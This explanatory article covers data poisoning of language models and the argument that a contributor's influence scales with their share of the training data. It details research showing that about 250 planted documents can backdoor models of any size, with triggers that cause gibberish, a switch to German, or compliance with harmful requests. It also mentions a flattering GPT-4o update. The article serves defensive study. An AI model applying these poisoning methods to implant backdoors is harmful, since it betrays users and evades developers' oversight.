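# Few-sample data poisoning and the limits of proportional influence bounds

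## How contributors shape a shared model, and the assumption that influence follows share

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a trained AI model does. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on text and ratings from millions of strangers. A contributor is any person or organisation whose data help train a shared model. Because all users talk to the same model, a contributor who changes it affects all of them.

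Few-sample data poisoning attacks need only a small number of planted documents or ratings, and that number stays roughly the same as the rest of the data grows. These attacks challenge an assumption often made by people who build or study shared models, that a contributor's influence is proportional to their share of the data. Under this assumption, someone who supplies a thousandth of the data can move the model by about a thousandth, and someone who supplies a billionth has almost no effect.

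### The training stages and who supplies them

Developers train a language model in stages, and different people supply the data for each. Most companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data behind its Olmo 3 models along with the models, so Olmo 3 is a convenient example.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and many of the habits of the people who wrote the text. The pretraining mix in *Olmo 3* (2025) contained 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material.

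Most contributors at this stage are people who wrote for the public web, and few of them meant to contribute to a model. A contributor's share of the training data depends on the developer's choices as well as on how much the contributor has written. The Olmo team, for example, reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates, sorted these by topic and quality, and let the best ones appear up to seven times in the final mix.

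After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. When prompted with the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it produced the right name and then went off topic to state governors, executive orders and the calendar.

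Fine-tuning, or later training on smaller, selected datasets, turns such a model into an assistant. The datasets typically pair prompts with good answers for the model to imitate. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes fine-tuning on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". The Olmo 3 recipe, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, uses 2.1 million examples at this stage. About 302,000 of them, or one in seven, came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot.

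People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so developers collect preference data. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some rating forms offer a finer scale, from "much better" to "much worse", but developers often reduce the rating to a choice between the two answers before training on it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts those choices to work in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard form the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers predict how often people will prefer A:

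$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison, and a one-point lead gives answer A about a 73% chance of winning. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Human raters take no part in this step, so their judgements affect the language model only through the reward model, which uses a limited set of comparisons to score answers that nobody has rated. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs, as the Olmo team did with about 150,000 pairs.

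Most raters for the best-known models are professionals, whose work developers buy through data vendors. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract at around half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Ordinary users also rate answers when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two replies. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. The company suspected that these thumbs ratings were one of several causes. AI models now also supply many of the comparisons between answers, and according to Lambert nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance between human and AI judgements.

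Current commercial models draw on much the same groups. Their developers publish short summaries of their data that broadly follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). GPT-6 Astra learned from more than ten trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own web crawler, partner organisations, users of ChatGPT and Codex whose settings allow it, vendors, hired professionals and older OpenAI models. Anthropic reports a similar mixture for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), including chats where users pressed a feedback button.

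The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and all of its post-training (fine-tuning and what follows it) at 45 billion. The data that most shape how the model answers are therefore less than one percent of the total. A contributor's thousand items would make up about 0.7% of the preference pairs, but only 0.00001% of the deduplicated web documents.

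### Poisoned items, backdoors and triggers

Suppose a prankster invents a village and publishes a few hundred web pages about it, each of which switches to rhyme as soon as the village's name appears. A developer's crawler collects the pages for training data, and the finished model answers in rhyme when a question mentions the village and in prose otherwise. Each page is a poisoned item, meaning a document, example or rating that somebody planted to change a model. The rest of the training data, which nobody has tampered with, is clean data.

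The prankster has implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, string or other feature, and here it is the village's name. To measure the result, a researcher might ask the model 100 questions that mention the village. If 87 of the answers rhyme, the attack success rate is 87%. The researcher would also ask questions without the name, to see whether the model otherwise behaves normally.

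An attacker usually wants a backdoored model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a village's name. Ordinary testing can therefore miss the backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They consider two ways attackers could introduce poisoned data. Attackers could publish or alter pages on the public web, which earlier research found practical. They could also infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. Poisoning does not require a trigger. A rater who always marks down answers of a certain kind, whatever their quality, is trying to shift the model's behaviour in general.

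### The averaging argument

Intuitively, the prankster's few hundred pages should have little effect among trillions of tokens. A precise version of this intuition is the proportional influence bound, the claim that a contributor can change a model at most in proportion to their share of the data.

For a true average the claim is a theorem with a one-line proof. Let $n$ people each report a number between 0 and 1, and let the result be the mean:

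$$m = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}$$

If one person changes their report from $x$ to $x'$ while the others keep theirs, the mean of all $n$ reports moves by $|x'-x|/n$. Both $x$ and $x'$ lie between 0 and 1, so the mean moves by at most $1/n$, which is 0.1 when $n = 10$ and 0.000001 when $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

Suppose ten people rate a restaurant. Nine give it 0.5, and the tenth thinks it deserves 0.6, which would make the mean 0.51. By reporting 1 instead, the tenth person raises the mean by 0.04, to 0.55. Among a million raters, the same exaggeration would raise it by 0.0000004.

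Likewise, $k$ people acting together can move the mean by at most $k/n$, which is exactly their share. Shifting it by 0.1 takes at least one person out of ten, or 100,000 out of a million. The number of people needed for a given shift grows in proportion to $n$, so a mean taken over more people is harder to manipulate.

Each contributor's influence on an average follows their share of the reports when every report has a minimum and maximum value and all reports have equal weight. If people report their income in dollars with no upper limit, a single liar can raise a whole city's mean by any amount.

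The picture partly fits AI, because training averages the model's errors. At each step the program computes the error on every item in a batch, averages those errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average. One item among many has a small weight in that average. But users see the model's behaviour, which depends on whatever parameters make the average error small, and the proof above puts no limit on how far those parameters, or the answer to one particular question, can move when a few items change.

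### Why small influence would keep people honest

Besides improving security, the bound would give contributors less reason to lie. Someone who rates answers might overstate a preference to pull the model their way, but this helps them only if it changes the outcome. If no contributor can change the outcome much, nobody can gain much by lying, whatever they want. Economists call a system with this property approximately incentive compatible, or approximately strategyproof.

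McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, connected the argument to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee from computer science that a change in one person's data barely alters the probability of any result. It was designed to keep outsiders from learning about individuals, but McSherry and Talwar saw that it also limits the incentive to lie. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, trace the underlying idea through earlier economics on large auctions and exchange markets, and observe that people without influence "might as well be truthful". *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same aim to AI training, defining a form of RLHF in which the people who label preference data have at most a limited incentive to misreport.

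Small influence does not fully guarantee honest reports. Pai and Roth (2013) explain in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* that if $k$ people coordinate, the limit on what they can gain by lying is about $k$ times looser. They also relay the objection that when no report changes the outcome much, every report is nearly optimal, including a careless or false one, so raters lose the motive to take care as well as the motive to lie. Nissim and colleagues answer this by choosing between two rules at random. The low-influence rule nearly always decides the outcome, but with a small probability a different rule applies, under which an honest answer serves the rater best.

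A harder problem is that a contributor with a tiny share can still have a large influence. Pai and Roth illustrate this with a planner who sends a crowd to the beach or the mountains. In a version with 1,000,001 people, everyone likes company, and each person privately prefers one of the two places. The planner sends everyone to the place that fewer people say they prefer. If 500,000 people prefer the beach and 500,001 prefer the mountains, everyone goes to the beach. But if one mountain lover claims to prefer the beach, everyone goes to the mountains, and the liar's payoff doubles from 5 to 10.

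One report in a million decided the whole outcome because the rule has a threshold, which a mean does not. Only experiments or a theory of training can establish whether a trained model has any such thresholds.

### Attacks as percentages

Poisoning researchers long stated the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data, which built in the assumption that influence is proportional to share. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier pretraining experiment in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the corpus, which sounds small. The table below converts that percentage into a number of documents, using the average length of the poisoned documents in their own experiments, 1,680 tokens. The first two rows assume the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

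| Training text | 0.1% of it | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (a model with 600 million parameters) | 12 million tokens | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 260 million tokens | about 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 5.9 billion tokens | about 3.5 million |
| more than 10 trillion tokens (GPT-6 Astra) | more than 10 billion tokens | about 6 million or more |

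If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to plant proportionally more poison. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the experiments with Souly, called this assumption unrealistic because nobody is likely to plant that much.

Older poisoning results, reported as percentages, could not show that share was what mattered, because an experiment with a single corpus size cannot separate share from count. An attack that succeeds with 0.1% of a million documents has also succeeded with a thousand documents, so the result fits either explanation. An effect is share-governed if it depends on the fraction of poisoned items and count-governed if it depends on their number. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned items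 fixed. Souly and colleagues did this and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size they trained.

Influence can also be concentrated without an attacker. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to a reward designed for one optional personality, "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in responses without the personality as in responses with it. Because the 2.5% is a share of responses rather than of training data, the case does not test the proportional bound. Still, someone who looked only at the average response would have had little reason to notice the goblins at first.

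Every report counts equally towards a mean, which is a single number, whereas a language model gives a different answer to each prompt, and a contributor may care about only one of those answers. If the model still behaves like an average, adding more contributors is enough to protect it. Otherwise, its operator needs another way to limit each contributor's influence. Does a trained model behave like an average, and if only sometimes, for which behaviours?

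## Influence averaged over all prompts and influence on one prompt

A contributor can have a large influence on a few prompts and none on the rest, so anyone who claims that a contributor's influence is small needs to specify whether it is small on average or on every prompt.

### Two measures of influence

Compare a model trained on everybody's data with a second model trained in the same way but without contributor $i$'s data. Let $P_x(y)$ be the probability that the first model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_x^{-i}(y)$ the same probability for the second. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so both probabilities are averages over many training runs. The contributor's pointwise influence at $x$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

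$$I_i(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P_x(y) - P_x^{-i}(y)\right|$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. If it would answer "yes" 60% of the time without the contributor, the pointwise influence is 0.1. The measure runs from 0, when the models with and without the contributor behave identically, to 1, when they never give the same answer.

Average influence weights each prompt by $\mu(x)$, the fraction of all prompts that it makes up. Worst-case influence is the largest value at any prompt:

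$$\bar{I}_i = \sum_x \mu(x)\, I_i(x) \qquad\qquad I_i^{\max} = \max_x I_i(x)$$

A backdoor that fires on one prompt in a million and changes the answer completely has an average influence of 0.000001, but its pointwise influence on a triggered prompt is 1. If the model answers a billion prompts, the backdoor changes a thousand answers, and everyone who sends a triggered prompt gets a changed answer.

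The average influence limits, to some extent, the influence on individual topics. If a topic makes up a fraction $f$ of all prompts, the mean influence within it is at most $\bar{I}_i/f$. With an average influence of one in a million, this bound is 0.0001 for a topic that makes up 1% of prompts. For a topic that makes up one prompt in ten million, the bound is 10, which is no limit because influence cannot exceed 1.

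The simplest pointwise measure of influence is the change in a model's error on one test example when a single training item is left out. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces this measure to statistical work from 1982. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model's output on each prompt with that of a model trained without a given copyrighted work.

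Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, study learning methods that are $\gamma$-uniformly stable, meaning that changing one training example changes the probability of any prediction, at any input, by at most $\gamma$. They note that this gives some protection against an attacker who wants to change one chosen prediction. A well-known way to achieve it is to train separate models on separate parts of the data and average them, so that each example affects only one model, but this requires much more data. Dagan and Feldman found methods that need less data for sorting inputs into two classes, a far simpler task than answering prompts. Their guarantee also limits only the effect of each example, so an attacker with 250 examples could still move a prediction by up to $250\gamma$.

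Influence also depends on what changes between the two models. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) separates three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to the data, and whether to retrain the model or only adjust it. The definitions above involve removing all of a contributor's items at once and retraining from the start. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) points out that near-duplicates of an item may have the same effect on the model, so removing items one at a time can hide their effect.

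Near-duplicates can also hide influence when they come from different contributors. Suppose ten people each plant the same 250 pages about an invented village. If one person's pages are removed, 2,250 planted pages remain, and the model probably answers as before. Each person's measured influence is then close to 0, although the ten together determine the answer. To detect their combined influence, an auditor has to treat the group as a single contributor.

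### What a lie can gain

Suppose a contributor chooses between honest and false data. Honest data lead to a distribution of outcomes $p$, false data lead to $p'$, and the total variation distance between them is at most $e$. Let $u(y)$ be the contributor's utility from outcome $y$, with lowest value $u_{\min}$ and range $R$, the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The expected gain from lying is

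$$\sum_y \big(p'(y)-p(y)\big)\big(u(y)-u_{\min}\big) \;\le\; R\sum_{y:\,p'(y)>p(y)}\big(p'(y)-p(y)\big) \;\le\; eR$$

Subtracting $u_{\min}$ changes nothing, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. We get the first inequality by keeping only the outcomes that the lie made more likely and valuing each at the full range. The total probability added to those outcomes is the total variation distance, which gives the second inequality.

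If the best outcome is worth $1,000 more to someone than the worst, and their lie moves the distribution of outcomes by at most 0.001, they gain at most one dollar. Lying is not worthwhile if the effort or risk outweighs that gain. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) uses the same inequality in proofs about mechanisms, which are rules, such as those of an auction, that turn people's reports into outcomes.

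Influence is defined by comparing a model trained with a contributor's data to one trained without it. A contributor's gain from lying depends on the difference between the model trained with their false data and the one trained with their honest data. If neither version of the data has an influence above $e$, these two models are at most $2e$ apart, so the limit on the gain from lying doubles.

Most contributors do not care equally about every answer. Let $w(x)$ be the importance that someone attaches to prompt $x$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $d(x)$ be the distance that their lie moves the answers to $x$. Their gain is at most

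$$R\sum_x w(x)\,d(x)$$

Now suppose the lie implants the one-in-a-million backdoor. Someone who values prompts in proportion to their use has $w(x)=\mu(x)$ and can gain at most a millionth of $R$, or a tenth of a cent in the $1,000 example. A company that cares only about questions on its own product can gain the full $1,000 by making the product's name the trigger. The same bound on average influence applies to both, but only the company has much reason to lie.

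Many contributors fall between these two. If no contributor weights any prompt more than $c$ times its share of use, each gains at most $c$ times the average shift times $R$. At $c = 1{,}000$ the backdoor is worth at most 0.1% of the range, and at $c = 1{,}000{,}000$ it can be worth the full range. A bound on average influence therefore deters contributors with broad interests. Advertisers and political campaigns often have narrow interests, and for them only a bound on influence over the relevant prompts removes the incentive.

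### Counting the documents that bear on a prompt

A simple counting model illustrates why a few documents can dominate one prompt. Suppose $k$ planted documents and $m$ genuine documents bear on the prompt, and the trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of those documents. The planted answer then gets weight

$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

| Genuine documents on the prompt | Weight of 250 planted documents |
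|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. Adding a billion documents about other subjects would not change the weight, because the denominator contains only the data on that prompt.

Under the same formula, the effect of planted documents can depend on their share of the corpus or on their number, according to how $m$ changes as the corpus grows. If one document in a million is about a topic, a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 10,000 on it and a corpus of 100 billion contains 100,000. The weight of 250 planted documents then falls from 2.4% to 0.25%, so share matters. If only the attacker mentions the trigger, $m$ stays at zero and adding clean data does not reduce the planted documents' weight. Rare subpopulations in the data, and data voids (topics on which few people have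 published anything), are close to this second case.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) also ties vulnerability to the particular input. It conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. Suppose a learner must see five documents on a topic that appears in one document in a million. It then needs about 5 million documents in all, so a defence could tolerate at most about 2,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion. For a topic a thousand times rarer, the limit is about two.

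Experiments on contradictory training data partly support the counting model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that four language models fine-tuned on conflicting versions of the same facts kept both versions and gave them nearly equal probability, for example 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a stricter test on small models trained from scratch. The corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly, so a model that weighted solutions by their frequency would give the correct ones 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. They got 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, so length explains about half of the shortfall.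 When the errors were random, the correct solutions got 59% in the largest of these models, which had 86 million parameters.

The model had therefore partly filtered out scattered mistakes but not a consistent falsehood, and an attacker who repeats one story is supplying something like a consistent falsehood. The pattern has exceptions. When one consistent rule altered only the first multiplication, the model shifted some probability from the rule's answer to the correct one.

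Documents also differ in how much they influence a model. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when sources conflict, models favour formal text and text with fewer spelling errors, and that larger models do so more strongly. Planted documents written this way might therefore get more than proportional weight. If each planted document had three times the weight of a genuine one, 250 of them alongside 10,000 genuine documents would have 7% of the total weight instead of 2.4%.

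The counting model also fails when $m=0$. It gives one planted document the same weight as 250, but a model usually needs more than one example to learn a behaviour. The formula describes competition between answers the model has already learned and does not account for how many documents it takes to teach one.

### Poison rate and performance on ordinary text

The poisoned share of the training data matters more clearly when the outcome is an average. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how far poisoned pretraining data worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. They trained five models, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text mixed with poisoned chats in which a trigger preceded either gibberish or a passage in French. For each poison rate, they compared the model with a clean one of the same design, trained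 on the same number of tokens.

Their measure was perplexity on clean text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, approximately followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$, the fraction of training tokens that were poisoned:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

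The exponent $a$ determines how much dilution helps.

| Exponent $a$ | Damage that remains when the poison rate falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0 | 100% |

In both the smaller and the larger models, the exponent started near 1, which is strict proportionality. During training it fell towards 0 in the smaller models but rose above 1 in the larger ones, where dilution therefore reduced the damage more than proportionally.

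Each model size had a fixed number of training tokens, so the experiments alone cannot separate the effect of the poisoned samples' share of the training data from the effect of their number, but the theory can because it treats the poison rate and the amount of data as separate quantities.

Halder and colleagues first prove that under smooth conditions $a$ should generally be 2. With a single parameter $\theta$ the argument is short. Near its minimum $\theta_0$, the clean loss (the model's average error on clean data) is $\frac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If the poisoned data pull on the parameter with gradient $g$, the minimum moves by about $\varepsilon g/h$, in proportion to the poison's share. The clean loss then rises by

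$$\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}\right)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2 g^2}{2h}$$

Near a minimum of the loss, the damage from a small shift in the parameters grows with the square of the shift. If the shift is proportional to the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter, which gives $a=2$. The measured exponents do not fit this prediction. One reason may be that training stops where the loss on new text still has a slope. The damage is then proportional to $\varepsilon$, which gives $a=1$.

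Halder and colleagues explain fractional exponents by solving a regression problem in which each example carries information about only one of many unknown coefficients. The probability that a clean example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so extremely large clean examples are more common when $q$ is smaller. The fitting procedure caps large examples at a threshold $\tau$. A higher cap preserves more of the clean signal but also lets the poison affect the fit more, and the best cap balances these two effects.

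Suppose there are a million coefficients and 3 million examples, of which 0.1% are poisoned. Each coefficient has about three clean examples. The 3,000 poisoned examples fall on about 0.3% of the coefficients, which have too little clean data to outweigh even one poisoned example. The error on such a coefficient is of order $\tau$ whatever the poison rate, so the poison adds average damage proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$. With 3 billion examples, each coefficient would have about 2,997 clean examples and three poisoned ones. The clean data would then dilute the poison on every coefficient, reducing the error to order $\varepsilon\tau$ and the damage to order $\varepsilon^2\tau^2$.

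After adding the clean signal lost to the cap and choosing the best $\tau$, the total damage scales as follows:

$$\text{scarce data: } \varepsilon^{q/(q+2)} \qquad\qquad \text{ample data: } \varepsilon^{2-2/q}$$

For $q=2$, the exponent is 0.5 when data are scarce and 1 when they are ample, so cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would leave 10% of the damage in the first case and 1% in the second. Simulations matched both formulas for values of $q$ between 1.5 and 4.

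In the scarce regime, lowering the poison rate reduces the average damage only because it corrupts fewer coefficients. The damage to each corrupted coefficient stays the same. Average influence therefore falls with the poison rate while pointwise influence stays high, much as in the counting model when $m$ is small.

Halder and colleagues connect the regression problem to language models by arguing that limited training time acts like the cap $\tau$. They call this mechanism only plausible because they have not tested several of its assumptions. They also warn that the measured power law may not hold at very small poison rates, where the scarce-data exponent could apply instead.

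Their experiments used higher rates than backdoor studies do. For comparison, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each are together only 0.00016% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Clean perplexity would also reveal little about a backdoor. If triggers appeared in a millionth of the test text, and the backdoor made the correct next token 22,000 times less probable there, perplexity over the whole test would rise by only about 0.001%.

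## The 250-document pretraining experiments

Most earlier poisoning studies varied the poisoned percentage of a fixed amount of training data. The attacks in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), for example, replaced 1% to 10% of 5,200 fine-tuning examples. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of several sizes with 0.1% of the data poisoned, but they used the same number of tokens for every model, as Souly and colleagues point out.

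Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, counted poisoned examples instead. They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten sets of reviews and comments, and tried to make the models judge any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. With 100 mislabelled poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, in thirteen tasks outside its training data. With 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, it misjudged 55.6%. In both cases, the poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their result cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number either.

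### Design

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, for a total of 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three different random seeds, producing 72 models.

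The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after developers have taught the model to refuse them.

To test a model, the researchers let it continue 300 held-out pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. If the model gave the $T$ tokens of its continuation the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, then

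$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

The measure of success was the increase in perplexity when the trigger was present. Perplexity is high when a model writes gibberish, because the model is picking almost at random among thousands of tokens, each with a low probability. Souly and colleagues count an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text is then noticeably worse. They set this threshold by looking at outputs, but the exact value matters little, because the increase exceeded 200 by the end of the successful runs.

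### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents each corpus would need to match the share that 250 make up in the smallest corpus.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
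|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor. If the attack depended on the documents' share of the training data, they should have affected the smallest model much more than the largest. According to Anthropic's account of these runs, the 2-billion-parameter model began to write gibberish after about 45% of its training (roughly 110 poisoned documents), the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after 55% to 60% (roughly 140 to 150), and the 600-million-parameter model after about 75% (roughly 190). With 500 poisoned documents, all four models began to change after 20% to 25% of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 of them.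 Doubling the number of poisoned documents therefore made the backdoor appear earlier in training, when the models had seen a similar number of those documents.

Souly and colleagues call the required number of documents "near-constant". At each size tested, it was between 100 and 250, so it could have grown by a factor of at most 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of almost 22. If the number is proportional to $n^c$, where $n$ is the size of the corpus, then $c$ is at most about 0.3, compared with 1 if the attack needed a fixed share of the corpus. Even with $c=0.3$, a corpus as large as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would require only about 640 documents, if the same pattern holds so far beyond the tested range.

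In the main runs, larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models might learn the backdoor from fewer examples, which could hide a diluting effect of the clean text. Extra runs help rule this out by keeping model size fixed and using half or twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, about 150 to 250 in the 600-million-parameter model and 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model.

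### Switching language, and the effect of batches

Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from many stages of training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German, which replaces one fluent behaviour with another rather than reducing the output to gibberish.

The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and found that runs with the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates. They also took three saved copies of the model that had already seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each on batches that contained only poisoned samples. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) held equal, all three learned the backdoor within four batches, so four times as much earlier clean training had not made the model harder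 to poison.

When each batch contained more poisoned samples, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned samples in one batch contribute to a single update, while the same samples spread over 100 batches contribute to 100. If this is right, the number of poisoned samples is a good guide to whether an attack will succeed only when they are spread thinly, as a few hundred documents placed at random in a huge corpus usually are.

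A document is also an imprecise unit. Anthropic says that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make that page longer. A limit on the number of documents per contributor would not prevent this.

The backdoor weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text alone. They started with poisoned models whose attack success rates were close to 100% and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been distributed across batches. Souly and colleagues compared only three such distributions, so they draw no conclusion about which kind of backdoor lasts longest.

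### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so the group could vary the amount of clean data much more. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. When the backdoor made the model switch to German, attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

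In an appendix, Souly and colleagues searched for simple formulas that fit these results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they found

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^k}$$

where $b$ is about 0.9. As $k$ grows, the exponent $b^k$ approaches 0 and the success rate approaches 1. Solving for the number of poisoned examples that gives a success rate $s$ yields

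$$k = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/s)}\right)}{\ln(1/b)}$$

Here $n$ appears inside two logarithms, so $k$ grows extremely slowly. At a success rate of 80%, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs 17% more poison than one of 1,000, whatever the value of $b$. The formula for Llama gives 11%, and the one for Pythia does not contain $n$ at all. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. The formulas are therefore a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

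The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the training settings. When the researchers lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Multiplying the data by 100 changed the number less.

The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, later clean fine-tuning eventually removed the backdoor from Llama, and the attack success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Twenty poisoned examples could implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but 20 were too few when they all came at the end, where 100 were enough. Earlier clean fine-tuning had apparently made the model harder to poison, and 10,000 clean examples had a larger effect than 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this effect, which is an exception to their main finding because the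 amount of clean data changed the number of poisoned examples required.

### Why the count might matter more than the share

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, each on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. When the unwanted behaviour was answering harmful questions or expressing political bias, larger models generally learned more of it. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, the trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples, but add that their safety training may instead be easier to undo.

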